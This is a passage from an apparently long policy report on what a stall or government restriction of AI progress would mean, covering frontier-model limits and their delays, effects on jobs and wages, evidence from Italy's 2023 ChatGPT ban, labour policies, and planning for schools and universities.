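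| AI Futures Project: compute shares | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety work | The government, with outside auditors | The government lowers the shares after measuring abilities |
| AI Futures Project: age limit | Models less than about nine months old | The government | Each model reaches the required age |
| AI Futures Project: risk limit | For example, 1% existential risk a month | Outside assessors and the government | Assessed risk falls below the limit |
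| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Abilities the participating countries consider too dangerous | Countries, by agreement | Developers know with high confidence how to build such AI safely |

The limits in the table end either after a fixed waiting period, which companies can plan around, or when a safety condition is met. A limit of the second kind could last a week or a decade, and a company with a lot of money at stake would keep arguing that it had met the condition.

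### How much time they would gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the median predictions of the AI Futures Project's model for Amodei's proposals. The ranges around these medians are wide.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

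The total delay is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep using the previous model while they wait for a new one. A laboratory loses only the difference between what the two models would have contributed. The estimate for the longer wait is also on the high side, because it assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait is hopelessly short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Even if each wait delayed progress by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 12 weeks. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now puts the reduced speed at 85 km/h.

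Lifland is less dismissive of the 14-day wait, partly because a laboratory that practises a short wait will find a long one easier. That seems a fair defence of it as a rehearsal, but it does little to slow progress.

### Whether a limit would survive competition

Some critics suspect that the laboratories want rules to protect themselves, a form of *regulatory capture*. When Amodei asked in June for the government to have legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days before it raised the idea of a pause.

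Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would spare most small firms but still burden a newcomer just as it became a serious competitor. But a company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for two provisions quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which would let states pass stricter laws and hold companies fully liable for harm even when they had obeyed the rules. Self-interest is more likely to affect the details, such as the choice of measure that determines which laboratory the rules cover first.

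Competition between laboratories is a more serious threat to any limit. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads. A credible slowdown would require several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic's own delay in November lasted only six weeks, but that is a noticeable setback when American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

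Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Suppose it is nine months, and the United States alone halts progress for a year. If Chinese laboratories keep their pace, they will finish the year three months ahead. But Lifland and colleagues argue that an American pause would slow them too, since they would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer new methods to steal. At half their usual pace, they would gain six months and still be three months behind. The November rule on remote chips would help the United States stay ahead during such a pause if it slows Chinese laboratories as much as Moonshot fears.

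A waiting period that sets developers back 3.5 to 5 months fits within the lead even on the pessimistic assumption, but a delay of several years does not. Lifland believes that getting the risk very low would take many years, and would therefore have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, show China it was serious and try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, American laboratories would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and would rely on tighter export controls to create room for a modest slowdown. This approach looks much more likely to become law and to last, mainly because it would require so little of anyone.

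Open-weight models would also weaken a limit on American companies, because developers elsewhere would keep improving them. If the best open-weight model were eight months behind American models when the limit stopped their progress, and it kept improving at the same pace, anyone could download a model at the permitted level eight months later. American companies would then be selling something that customers could get free. They would press the government to lift the limit or extend it to foreign open-weight models, but the government would struggle to extend it without an international agreement.

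A company or state might also break the rules in secret. A training run on 100,000 chips is difficult to hide because it needs as much electricity as a town. But if methods improve threefold a year, the same result takes about 33,000 chips after one year and 11,000 after two, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. Evaluators inside a laboratory can help catch violations there, but even they would find a waiting period hard to enforce. They would have to tell whether a researcher was using the new model for security work, which Anthropic's version allows, or to improve the next model, even though both tasks may involve editing the same code.

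### How much of a pause is lost afterwards

An overhang could make progress faster after a restriction than it was before. Suppose that a pause lasts one year and that progress afterwards runs *k* times as fast as before. If an ability was *M* years away when the pause began, it now arrives after 1 + *M*/*k* years, so the remaining delay is

1 − *M*(1 − 1/*k*) years,

or zero once progress has caught up.

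| Speed after the pause | Delay to an ability that was one year away | Delay to an ability that was two years away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times as fast | 15 months | 18 months |
| Unchanged | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 times as fast | 9.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 8 months | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | None |

At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40-hour tasks to 400-hour tasks, or ten working weeks, would take a year. If progress ran 1.5 times as fast after the pause, it would take eight months. The pause would then have gained eight months, with four lost to the faster progress. The table includes a row for slower progress because a pause might also drive away investors and researchers, who would not all return as soon as it ended.

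Accumulated chips alone would probably not make up for most of the year's lost progress. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year during the pause, Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that using it all in larger training runs would raise the time horizon about 1.5-fold, compared with tenfold in a normal year at the recent pace. That would recover about two of the twelve months, plus whatever the laboratories gained from running more experiments.

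Anthropic's six-week delay stops a pretraining run but not research, which matters more. Lifland estimates that it will put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, about 5% of the delay, although Lifland's model probably understates the effect slightly. The delay gives the company time to improve its security, but a government that copied it to slow progress would achieve little.

To gain much time, a limit needs to cover experiments as well as large training runs. If a ban expires on a fixed date, laboratories can prepare their largest run to start as soon as it ends. With the compute shares that Lifland and colleagues propose, a government could instead lower the minimum share used to serve customers from 70% to 65%, measure what the next models could do, and only then decide whether to lower it again.

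## What a stall or restriction would mean for jobs

If AI stopped improving, employers would still need years to work out how to use the systems they already have, and some people would lose work to AI during that time. A stall would mainly protect jobs that depend on abilities no AI system has yet. A restriction on access could also return work to people, but only while it lasted and only where employers had no good substitute for the restricted systems.

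### Why employment would keep changing

AI that has stopped improving can still have a growing economic impact for as long as more people take it up, and most employers have barely started using it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of American firms, with 32% of employment, used AI in late 2025. Even those firms used it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues assume that by mid-2026 workers used AI about one time in ten on the kinds of task it affects. NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) quotes Korinek's remark that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

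Even in a stall, lower compute prices would lead firms to automate some additional tasks. Suppose a task takes an employee an hour and costs $40 in wages. AI can do it for $60 of compute, plus $10 for someone to spend 15 minutes checking the result. At $70, the firm keeps the employee. If compute became ten times cheaper, the total would drop to $16 and the firm would switch to AI, even though AI could do nothing new. Further cuts in compute prices would save at most another $6, because checking would still cost $10. AI would not become much more reliable in a stall, so the cost of checking would increasingly limit automation.

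Better products would matter at least as much as lower prices. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, cite an early estimate that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of the tasks American workers do. With software built around the model, the estimate rose to 47–56%. Developers could keep writing such software for years after the models stopped improving.

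Research is one job where AI systems can already do more than people ask of them. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary AI agents a topic and told them to make useful progress. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, draft papers and proofs that Gusev and Bernal Neira would need months to review them. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. They conclude that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical work in fields like theirs, although most researchers do not yet work this way. Researchers in these fields would remain exposed to automation in a stall, because existing models would still be able to do this work.

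The effect of a stall on a particular job therefore depends on why AI is not doing the work yet. A stall would not protect a bookkeeper whose employer hasn't bought the available software, because the employer could still buy it next year. An electrician is much safer, because no robot on sale can rewire an old house. Many jobs contain both kinds of task. A lawyer might gradually lose routine contract review to existing systems but keep the difficult negotiations for as long as the stall lasted.

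Narayanan (2026) argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because technologies take time to spread. By the same reasoning, a missed milestone would not suddenly make everyone's job safe.

Some jobs depend on the AI boom. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Between May 2023 and October 2026, American companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI. A stall that ended the building boom could therefore eliminate more construction jobs within a year or two than all the layoffs companies have so far attributed to AI.

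### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

Korinek and colleagues built a model that estimates US wages and employment up to 2030 from assumptions about AI. *Cognitive occupations*, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs, employ 62.4% of workers. In the model, AI can take over some tasks in these occupations but none in the remaining jobs, such as construction and cleaning.

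The calculation starts with the share of all work that AI affects, *m*, and the share of occasions on which people actually use AI for that work, *d*. Multiplying them gives the share of the economy's work done with AI. Let *a* be the gain in productivity each time, measured as a logarithm, so that 0.30 means about 35% more output for the same cost. Labour accounts for 60% of income, so productivity across the economy rises by about

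0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*.

In the middle scenario, AI affects 30% of work in 2030, people use it 40% of the time, and the gain is 0.45. AI then does or assists 12% of all work, and productivity is about 3% higher.

The next step is to find out how many workers have to leave cognitive jobs. AI *automates* a task if it does the work alone and *augments* it if a person still does the work with AI's help. Let *ψ* be the automated share of AI's work and *ρ* the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated one. The fall in cognitive employment is roughly

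0.6 × *m* × *d* × [(1 − *ρ*) × *ψ* + 0.5 × (1 − *ψ*) × *a*].

Here 0.6 is the size of the other group divided by that of the cognitive group. It matches labour's share of income only by coincidence. The first term in the brackets is the work that machines take over, less the new work that appears. The second is the labour saved when AI helps people work faster. It is multiplied by 0.5 because cheaper services attract more customers, and in this model the extra demand absorbs half the saving. For the middle scenario, the formula gives a fall of about 4.5%. A little of that had already happened by mid-2026, and the full simulation gives a fall of 3.9% from then until 2030.

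Whether those workers become unemployed depends on wages and on how easily they can change occupation. Wages for cognitive work adjust slowly. Each year they close half the remaining gap to the level at which firms would employ everyone, and firms lay people off in the meantime. Looking for work in the other group is 17% as effective as looking in one's own in normal times and in the modest scenario, 8% in the substantial one and 4% in the extreme one.

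| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Work that AI affects (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for it (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | More than double |
| Automated share of AI's work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results for 2030** | | | |
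| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (normally 2.9%) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers (normally 3.8%) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

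The Anthropic Institute, which published the paper in September 2026, is part of Anthropic, a company that sells AI and benefits when people believe AI will be powerful. The paper's estimate of how much work AI already affects comes from records of how people use Claude. But Korinek and colleagues' starting value for the gain on each task is only about a quarter of what Anthropic had estimated from conversations with Claude. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and readers can enter their own assumptions in an online version of the model, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*

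Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults and ran the answers through the model. The typical result was close to the substantial scenario, with a 4.2% fall in cognitive employment. Opinions varied widely, and about 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

### Whether "modest" change is a stall

The modest scenario holds the productivity gain on each task fixed, as a stall might, but it assumes that AI affects more kinds of work in 2030 than in 2026 and that people use it twice as often. It mostly describes slow adoption, which could happen with or without a stall.

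A stall with rapid adoption looks quite different. The table below assumes that AI stopped improving in mid-2026, so it keeps the affected share of work at 14% and the productivity gain at 35%, and varies everything else. The figures come from the model's main equations and leave out the time people spend looking for work.

| AI stops improving in mid-2026, and by 2030... | Work done with AI | Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | Average wage compared with no AI |
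|---|---|---|---|
| people use it 20% of the time, with half of its work automated | 2.8% | −0.3% | +0.5% |
| people use it 60% of the time, with half of its work automated | 8.4% | −1.4% | +1% |
| people use it 60% of the time, with 90% of its work automated and no new human tasks | 8.4% | −4% | −1% |

In the last row, cognitive employment falls about as much as in the substantial scenario, even though AI has gained no new abilities. The average wage also falls slightly, though it rises in all three published scenarios. When a firm automates a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the owners of the machines, even if the firm saves very little. The savings are what make the economy richer and eventually raise other wages. In a stall, AI might remain what economists call a *so-so technology*, good enough to replace people but not good enough to make everyone much better off.

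So-so technologies also make it harder to compensate the people who lose income. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. Korinek and colleagues also describe a case with less productive AI, heavy automation and scarce capital, in which restoring that income would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

The last row rests on an extreme assumption about adoption, and firms might well move more slowly. But the 14% measures work for which people already use AI, so it could rise in a stall as they found new uses for the same models. The model also leaves out recessions and financial crises, which matter a great deal if the stall begins with a collapse in investment.

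### Junior workers in "Slow Burn"

In the UK Government Office for Science's "Slow Burn" scenario, where AI progress slows after 2028, job losses fall mainly on junior staff who carry out instructions. Software engineering, customer service, accountancy and large companies in general are hit hardest, while health and education lose few jobs. Some employers hire fewer people instead of cutting staff. The few new occupations mostly involve integrating AI into businesses or auditing it, and displaced workers often accept much lower pay to change careers.

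The Anthropic Institute's model can't show this pattern, because all workers within a group are identical and earn the same wage. In the model, someone who moves from an office to a building site immediately earns what other builders earn. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and cite research in which displaced workers earned 10–20% less in their next job, with the largest losses among those who changed occupation. "Slow Burn" seems the better guide to what happens to individual workers, although it gives no figures.

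A firm that cuts junior posts is also betting on continued AI progress. It loses little by not training people if AI soon learns to do senior work too, but if progress stalls, it will lack experienced staff it still needs. Suppose careers in a profession last 40 years, so that it must recruit 2.5% of its workforce each year to replace those who retire. If it recruits only half that number for ten years, it ends up 12.5% short, and the whole shortfall is among people with up to ten years' experience.

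"Slow Burn" also shows how work might change for people who keep their jobs. Many office workers supervise several agents, checking on them from time to time, and spend more of the day deciding what problem to solve and whether the answer is right. This work is demanding for beginners, who would have fewer routine tasks to learn from.

### Evidence from employment data so far

Researchers have found the clearest signs of an effect on jobs among young workers. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites American evidence of weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Stanford economists behind that evidence, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, updated it in August 2026. *No Widespread Displacement* found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% lower than among their peers.

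The Banque de France reached a similar but milder conclusion in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others, but total employment in those occupations has not noticeably fallen. This is consistent with firms keeping their staff and leaving some vacancies unfilled.

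Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must explain at least part of the decline.

The largest estimate, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Firms never hired most of the missing workers, and the report names AI as only a possible cause. The estimate is weaker evidence about AI than the Stanford study, because a comparison with an old trend also reflects everything else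 that changed, including higher interest rates and the correction after many technology firms overhired during the pandemic.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed jobs and their peers | Employment 19% lower in exposed jobs |
| Banque de France | Hiring of young people in more and less exposed occupations | Permanent hiring fell more in exposed occupations; no clear fall in headcount |
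| Statistics Canada | Hiring in more and less exposed jobs | No broad evidence of a substantial effect |
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | White-collar employment and its pre-pandemic trend | 1.5 million fewer jobs |

A stall would probably not bring the missing junior jobs back. If AI caused the decline, it began to do so with models much weaker than today's, and employers would still have today's models. If something else caused it, slower AI progress would not remove that cause. A stall would, however, help researchers separate the effects of adoption from those of new abilities. If the gap between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs kept widening for several years without AI improving, they could attribute more of it to adoption.

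### What happened when Italy banned ChatGPT

A restriction on access might have the opposite effect on workers from a stall, because it could take away tools they already use. The best evidence comes from Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks from 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. The ban was sudden and nationwide, so economists could compare Italian workers with similar people elsewhere who kept their access.

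Kreitmeir and Raschky studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two working days of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to publish a finished version of their software, but the rate then recovered. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose in Italy, as did use of the anonymity network Tor. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that people lost time finding ways around the block.

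The 50% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Publishing a finished version is rare, with a daily probability of about 2.4%, and the margin of error for the fall runs from about a tenth to about nine-tenths. Neither total activity on the site nor programmers who listed no organisation showed a clear change. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, found no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less of their routine work, such as fixing faults.

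*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and finds larger effects. It follows 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4% and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, knowledge-sharing activities, such as reviewing colleagues' code, rose by 9.6%.

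The studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that less experienced programmers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT. They report that Kreitmeir and Raschky found less experienced users produced more and better work without it. The studies' lengths may explain the difference, since the later Kreitmeir and Raschky paper covers only four days on either side of the ban, too short for most software projects. The measure of productivity could also matter, because Bonabi and colleagues count new projects and changes to code, and a beginner with ChatGPT might make many changes of little value. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, notes that studies of this kind usually lack data on individual tasks, which makes it hard to say why output changed.

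A longer ban today would probably harm workers more. When Italy's ban began, ChatGPT was four months old and people still remembered how to work without it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study of office workers who went without language models, cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers used them at work. The 6.4% loss in Italy is an average that includes programmers who never used ChatGPT. If 40% of the programmers used it, those users lost about 16% each. If 80% of programmers use AI now and would each lose the same amount, the average loss would be about 13%. It could be larger, because current models do far more of the work than ChatGPT did then.

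The Italian ban also provides no direct evidence about employment, because firms rarely change their staffing over a four-week interruption. In a long ban, a firm whose programmers produced 13% less would need about 15% more of them to do the same work. It would also have to charge more, so customers would order less. If the drop in orders offset half of the extra hiring, as in the Anthropic Institute's model, employment of programmers would rise by about 7%. A firm that expected the ban to end might fill the extra posts with temporary staff.

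Evasion makes the measured loss from Italy's ban smaller than the loss from a fully effective ban, although Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and concluded that it made little difference to their results. But people do evade such bans in practice. If a long restriction left open-weight models available, most people would switch to them, and employers would lose only the difference in quality. The Italian evidence is therefore most useful for judging the first weeks of a total ban and least useful for judging a lasting limit on frontier models alone.

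### Policies for a stall, a restriction and continued progress

A government that does not know which future it will face should prefer policies that would cost little if they proved unnecessary. Four common proposals differ considerably in how much they would cost in that case.

| Policy | Stall | Restriction | Continued progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits that rise with unemployment | Cheap unless investment collapses | Start quickly if firms close or lay off staff | Essential, but perhaps too small if unemployment stays high |
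| Wage insurance | Very useful, because displaced workers can find lower-paid jobs | Useful, especially if automation resumes suddenly | Useful until jobs themselves become scarce |
| Subsidies for hiring junior staff | Very useful, because firms will need experienced people later | Useful while the restriction lasts | May pay for jobs that AI soon takes over |
| Retraining | Has the best chance of working | Risky for jobs that exist only because of the restriction | Office skills may be out of date by the end of the course |

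*Benefits that rise with unemployment* are useful in all three futures because a government pays for them only when people are out of work and need not first agree on the cause. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes expanding unemployment insurance if unemployment reaches 10% and adding support for particular industries. It suggests considering a basic income or shared ownership of companies only if unemployment rises to unprecedented levels.

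In the substantial scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers rises by more than half, but the national rate reaches only 4.6%. A programme triggered by a national rate of 6% would never pay out. It would work better with a second trigger based on rising unemployment within an industry or group of occupations. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also argues for targeted policies because the effects of AI will be uneven.

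Unemployment insurance has two other weaknesses. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* warns that the American system pays only part of a worker's wage for a limited time and was never meant for large, prolonged disruption. It also covers only people who have lost a job, so it does little for a graduate whom nobody has hired. If the French and Burning Glass findings are right, many of the people AI has affected so far are in that position.

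*Wage insurance* pays workers part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job. Someone who goes from $70,000 a year to $60,000 might receive half the gap, or $5,000 a year, for two years. This fits "Slow Burn" well, where people find work but earn much less. It would also help if a restriction ended and firms automated several years' worth of tasks at once. In the extreme scenario it would help fewer people, because the main difficulty is finding a job at all.

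*Hiring subsidies* are the only one of the four that reaches young people before their first job. They are mainly a bet on a stall or slowdown, in which today's beginners would become the experienced staff that AI cannot replace. The bet is fairly cheap if the government reviews the subsidies every year and pays only for jobs that include real training. Some money will go to firms that would have hired the same people anyway.

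*Retraining* has a poor record. Windfall Trust's *AI & the Retraining Challenge* reviews American public programmes back to the 1930s and finds little evidence that they worked. Rapid AI progress makes retraining harder. During a two-year course, the length of software tasks AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold at the recent pace, but hardly at all in a stall. A large programme to teach particular office skills therefore makes most sense if progress stalls. Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends several kinds of training at once and more generous unemployment insurance, which seems wise when nobody knows which skills will last.

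Training for physical work looks safer, since wages outside the cognitive occupations rise in all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, but the model assumes that robots do not improve quickly before 2030. Moving into physical work will also be much harder for some people than for others. Unemployed sales and office workers who find a job take one outside the cognitive occupations 28% of the time, compared with 10% for managers and professionals.

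Of the three futures, only a restriction would let a government schedule its end. The government could announce the date well ahead, reopen access in stages, and expand wage insurance before employers start the automation they had been holding back.

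## What schools and universities can plan for

A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030. When that student applied, probably in late 2025, the best public models could complete software tasks of a few hours. By the end of the first term, they could complete tasks of about a working week. Schools take even longer to change what they teach. AI could stall, become restricted or keep improving before today's pupils finish their education, so the safest long-term commitments are to things worth teaching in all three cases.

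### How long educational decisions last

England is revising its national curriculum after a review that ministers commissioned in July 2024. The UK government's *Government Response to the Curriculum and Assessment Review* (2025) promised that schools would teach a new curriculum from 2028 and updated GCSEs, the exams pupils usually take at 16, from 2029. The first pupils will probably sit the new exams in 2031, seven years after the review began, and those who then take a three-year degree will graduate in about 2036. The Department for Education's *Education for all* (2026) opened a consultation on the draft curriculum on 30 November 2026.

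The OECD's *What does research say?* distinguishes between delays in recognising that a curriculum needs to change, in deciding what to do, and in putting the decision into practice. English schools will have four terms to prepare, according to the UK government's *New curriculum to give young people the skills for life and work*, and teachers need that time. Deciding is easier to speed up than preparing. The OECD's *What types of challenges do countries face in addressing curriculum time lag* describes countries that keep a flexible framework and regularly update parts of it instead of revising everything at once.

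Teaching content that dates slowly also helps. England's plans bring AI into GCSE study, and Woollacott (2026), in *AI to become GCSE subject under national curriculum overhaul*, expects lessons on spotting misinformation and protecting privacy. These lessons should still be useful in 2031, but lessons on operating a particular chatbot may not be.

The times in this table are rough, apart from England's.

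| Decision | Time needed to change it |
|---|---|
| Assignments, reading lists and rules on AI use | A term or a year |
| Software contracts | One to three years |
| Content of a four-year degree | A year or two to redesign, then four more until the first students finish |
| England's GCSEs | About seven years from review to first exams |
| Laboratories and workshops | 20 years or more |
| Permanent teaching posts | Up to 40 years |

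Recent enrolment changes in computing departments show how risky the last two rows can be. At the University of Tennessee, undergraduate computer-science enrolment rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025, according to MarketWatch (2026). At one lecturer for every 20 students, the university would have needed 19 more lecturers during the growth, and about six of them would have been left without enough students after the fall. Carleton College in Minnesota has 73 computer-science majors in its final year and 34 in the year below.

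### How enrolment has changed by field

These colleges are part of a national trend. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that total American enrolment rose only 0.2% between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, but that students moved between fields.

| Field | Four-year colleges | Two-year colleges | Graduate programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
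| Computer and information science | −12.4% | −12.3% | −10.4% |
| Health | +6.2% | +4.3% | +2.0% |

The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) names three influences: the cost of college, new federal loan limits for graduate students, and uncertainty about AI in technology fields. The loan limits can't explain the fall among undergraduates, and high costs should have hurt health courses too. That leaves the weaker job market for programmers, and AI is only one possible cause of that weakness.

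The decline also began before the rapid progress of 2026. Stanford awarded 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14%, as Bensen (2026) reports in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?* Most of those graduates would have chosen their subject by about 2024.

Students choose what to study based on the job market when they enrol, which may have changed by the time they graduate. If computing enrolment at four-year colleges kept falling 12.4% a year, it would be 41% lower after four years. If AI progress also stalled, software firms might be short of graduates in the early 2030s. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes interest in computing among students of other subjects. Some computing knowledge would be useful to them whether or not AI takes over most programming.

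### What to teach under each scenario

The table compares four subjects under a plateau at present abilities, a restriction that leaves only older models in use, and continued progress.

| Subject | Plateau | Restriction | Continued progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Planning large projects, testing AI's code and finding its faults | The same, with more code written by hand and practice in switching models | Mathematics, security and deciding what software should do; little on particular languages |
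| Writing | Building an argument, checking facts and editing drafts | The same, with more fact-checking, because older models invent more | Writing mainly as a way to learn to think |
| Nursing | Physical care and talking to patients; AI for notes and reminders | The same, with drills for working when a system disappears | Physical care; less time on paperwork and routine care plans |
| Electrical work | Wiring, fault-finding and safety; AI for quotes and looking up rules | Almost unchanged | Unchanged until robots improve |

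Programming changes most from one column to the next, and electrical work changes least. A college can therefore equip an electrical workshop for 20 years with more confidence than a university can build a computing block. The main threat to the workshop is a breakthrough in robotics, which would show up in factories and warehouses some years before robots could rewire old houses.

Under a restriction, unlike in the other scenarios, a course built around one closed model could lose access to it in the middle of a term, as Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours. Teachers can prepare for this by also testing assignments on an open-weight model, or by choosing tasks that don't need the strongest model.

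In every scenario, students need to know enough about the subject to recognise a bad answer. A first-year programming course can safely keep teaching how programs work, and instructors can choose the tools each September.

### How long checking AI's work would remain useful

If AI progress stalls, checking AI's work looks like a lasting skill, because AI would keep making mistakes at about the same rate and employers would keep paying people who could find them. In "Slow Burn", the Government Office for Science expects judgment and oversight to become more valuable in office work.

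Checking is worth paying for when

error rate × share of errors the checker finds × cost of an error > cost of checking.

Suppose an error costs $500, a checker finds 80% of errors, and each check costs $25. If AI makes an error in 10% of tasks, checking saves an average of $40 a task, which is more than it costs. If progress cuts the error rate to 2%, checking saves only $8 a task. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. If the checker found only 30% of errors, checking would not be worth the cost even at a 10% error rate, because it would save only $15 a task.

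The cost of a mistake matters just as much. If a wrong dose of medicine costs $100,000 on average, the first checker is worth paying when the error rate is above about 0.03%. So nurses may still be checking doses long after copywriters have stopped checking advertisements.

Law and custom could also keep people in jobs supervising AI. In two of the British scenarios, progress continues and AI can do most of what a remote worker does by about 2030. In "Augmented Growth", people still take part in most tasks for social, legal and practical reasons, including a shortage of compute. In "Transformation Economy", commercial pressure pushes them out. A student who trains only to supervise AI is relying on either a stall or the "Augmented Growth" outcome.

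Schools would struggle to teach checking AI's work as a separate skill. The UK government argues that pupils learn critical thinking and problem solving best within a subject. The same seems true of checking AI's work, since someone who has never written a program will have trouble finding the fault in one. Students who will supervise AI still need to do some of the work themselves first.

### Experiments on learning with AI

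Students who use AI often produce better work, but recent experiments disagree about whether they learn more. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. In the experiment, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Half of the computer rooms, chosen at random, allowed AI. Every student then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

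The students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. A week later the gain was 0.21 standard deviations. Only about 70% of those allowed to use AI did so. If access made no difference to the rest, the users gained about 0.4 standard deviations on the first test.

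*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found that people who lost access to an AI assistant went on to solve fewer problems than people who had never had one. The researchers gave adults recruited online a series of fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group ask an AI assistant that already had the answers. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more alone. The first experiment probably exaggerated the gap between the groups, because the researchers excluded more weak participants from the group without AI. In the second, they corrected this with a test at the start, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

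*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares results from several studies, including one by Shen and Tamkin on professional software engineers learning a new code library. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) asked students to recall a line of code they had just submitted.

| Study | Participants | Result without AI, for those who had used it or could have |
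|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | +0.28 standard deviations at once, +0.21 after a week |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 1 | 305 adults | 57% of problems solved, against 74% (−0.45) |
| Liu and colleagues, experiment 2 | 585 adults | 71% of problems solved, against 77% (−0.20) |
| Shen and Tamkin | Professional software engineers | Quiz scores 17% lower (−0.74) |
| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 programming students | 48% recalled a line accurately, against 85% |

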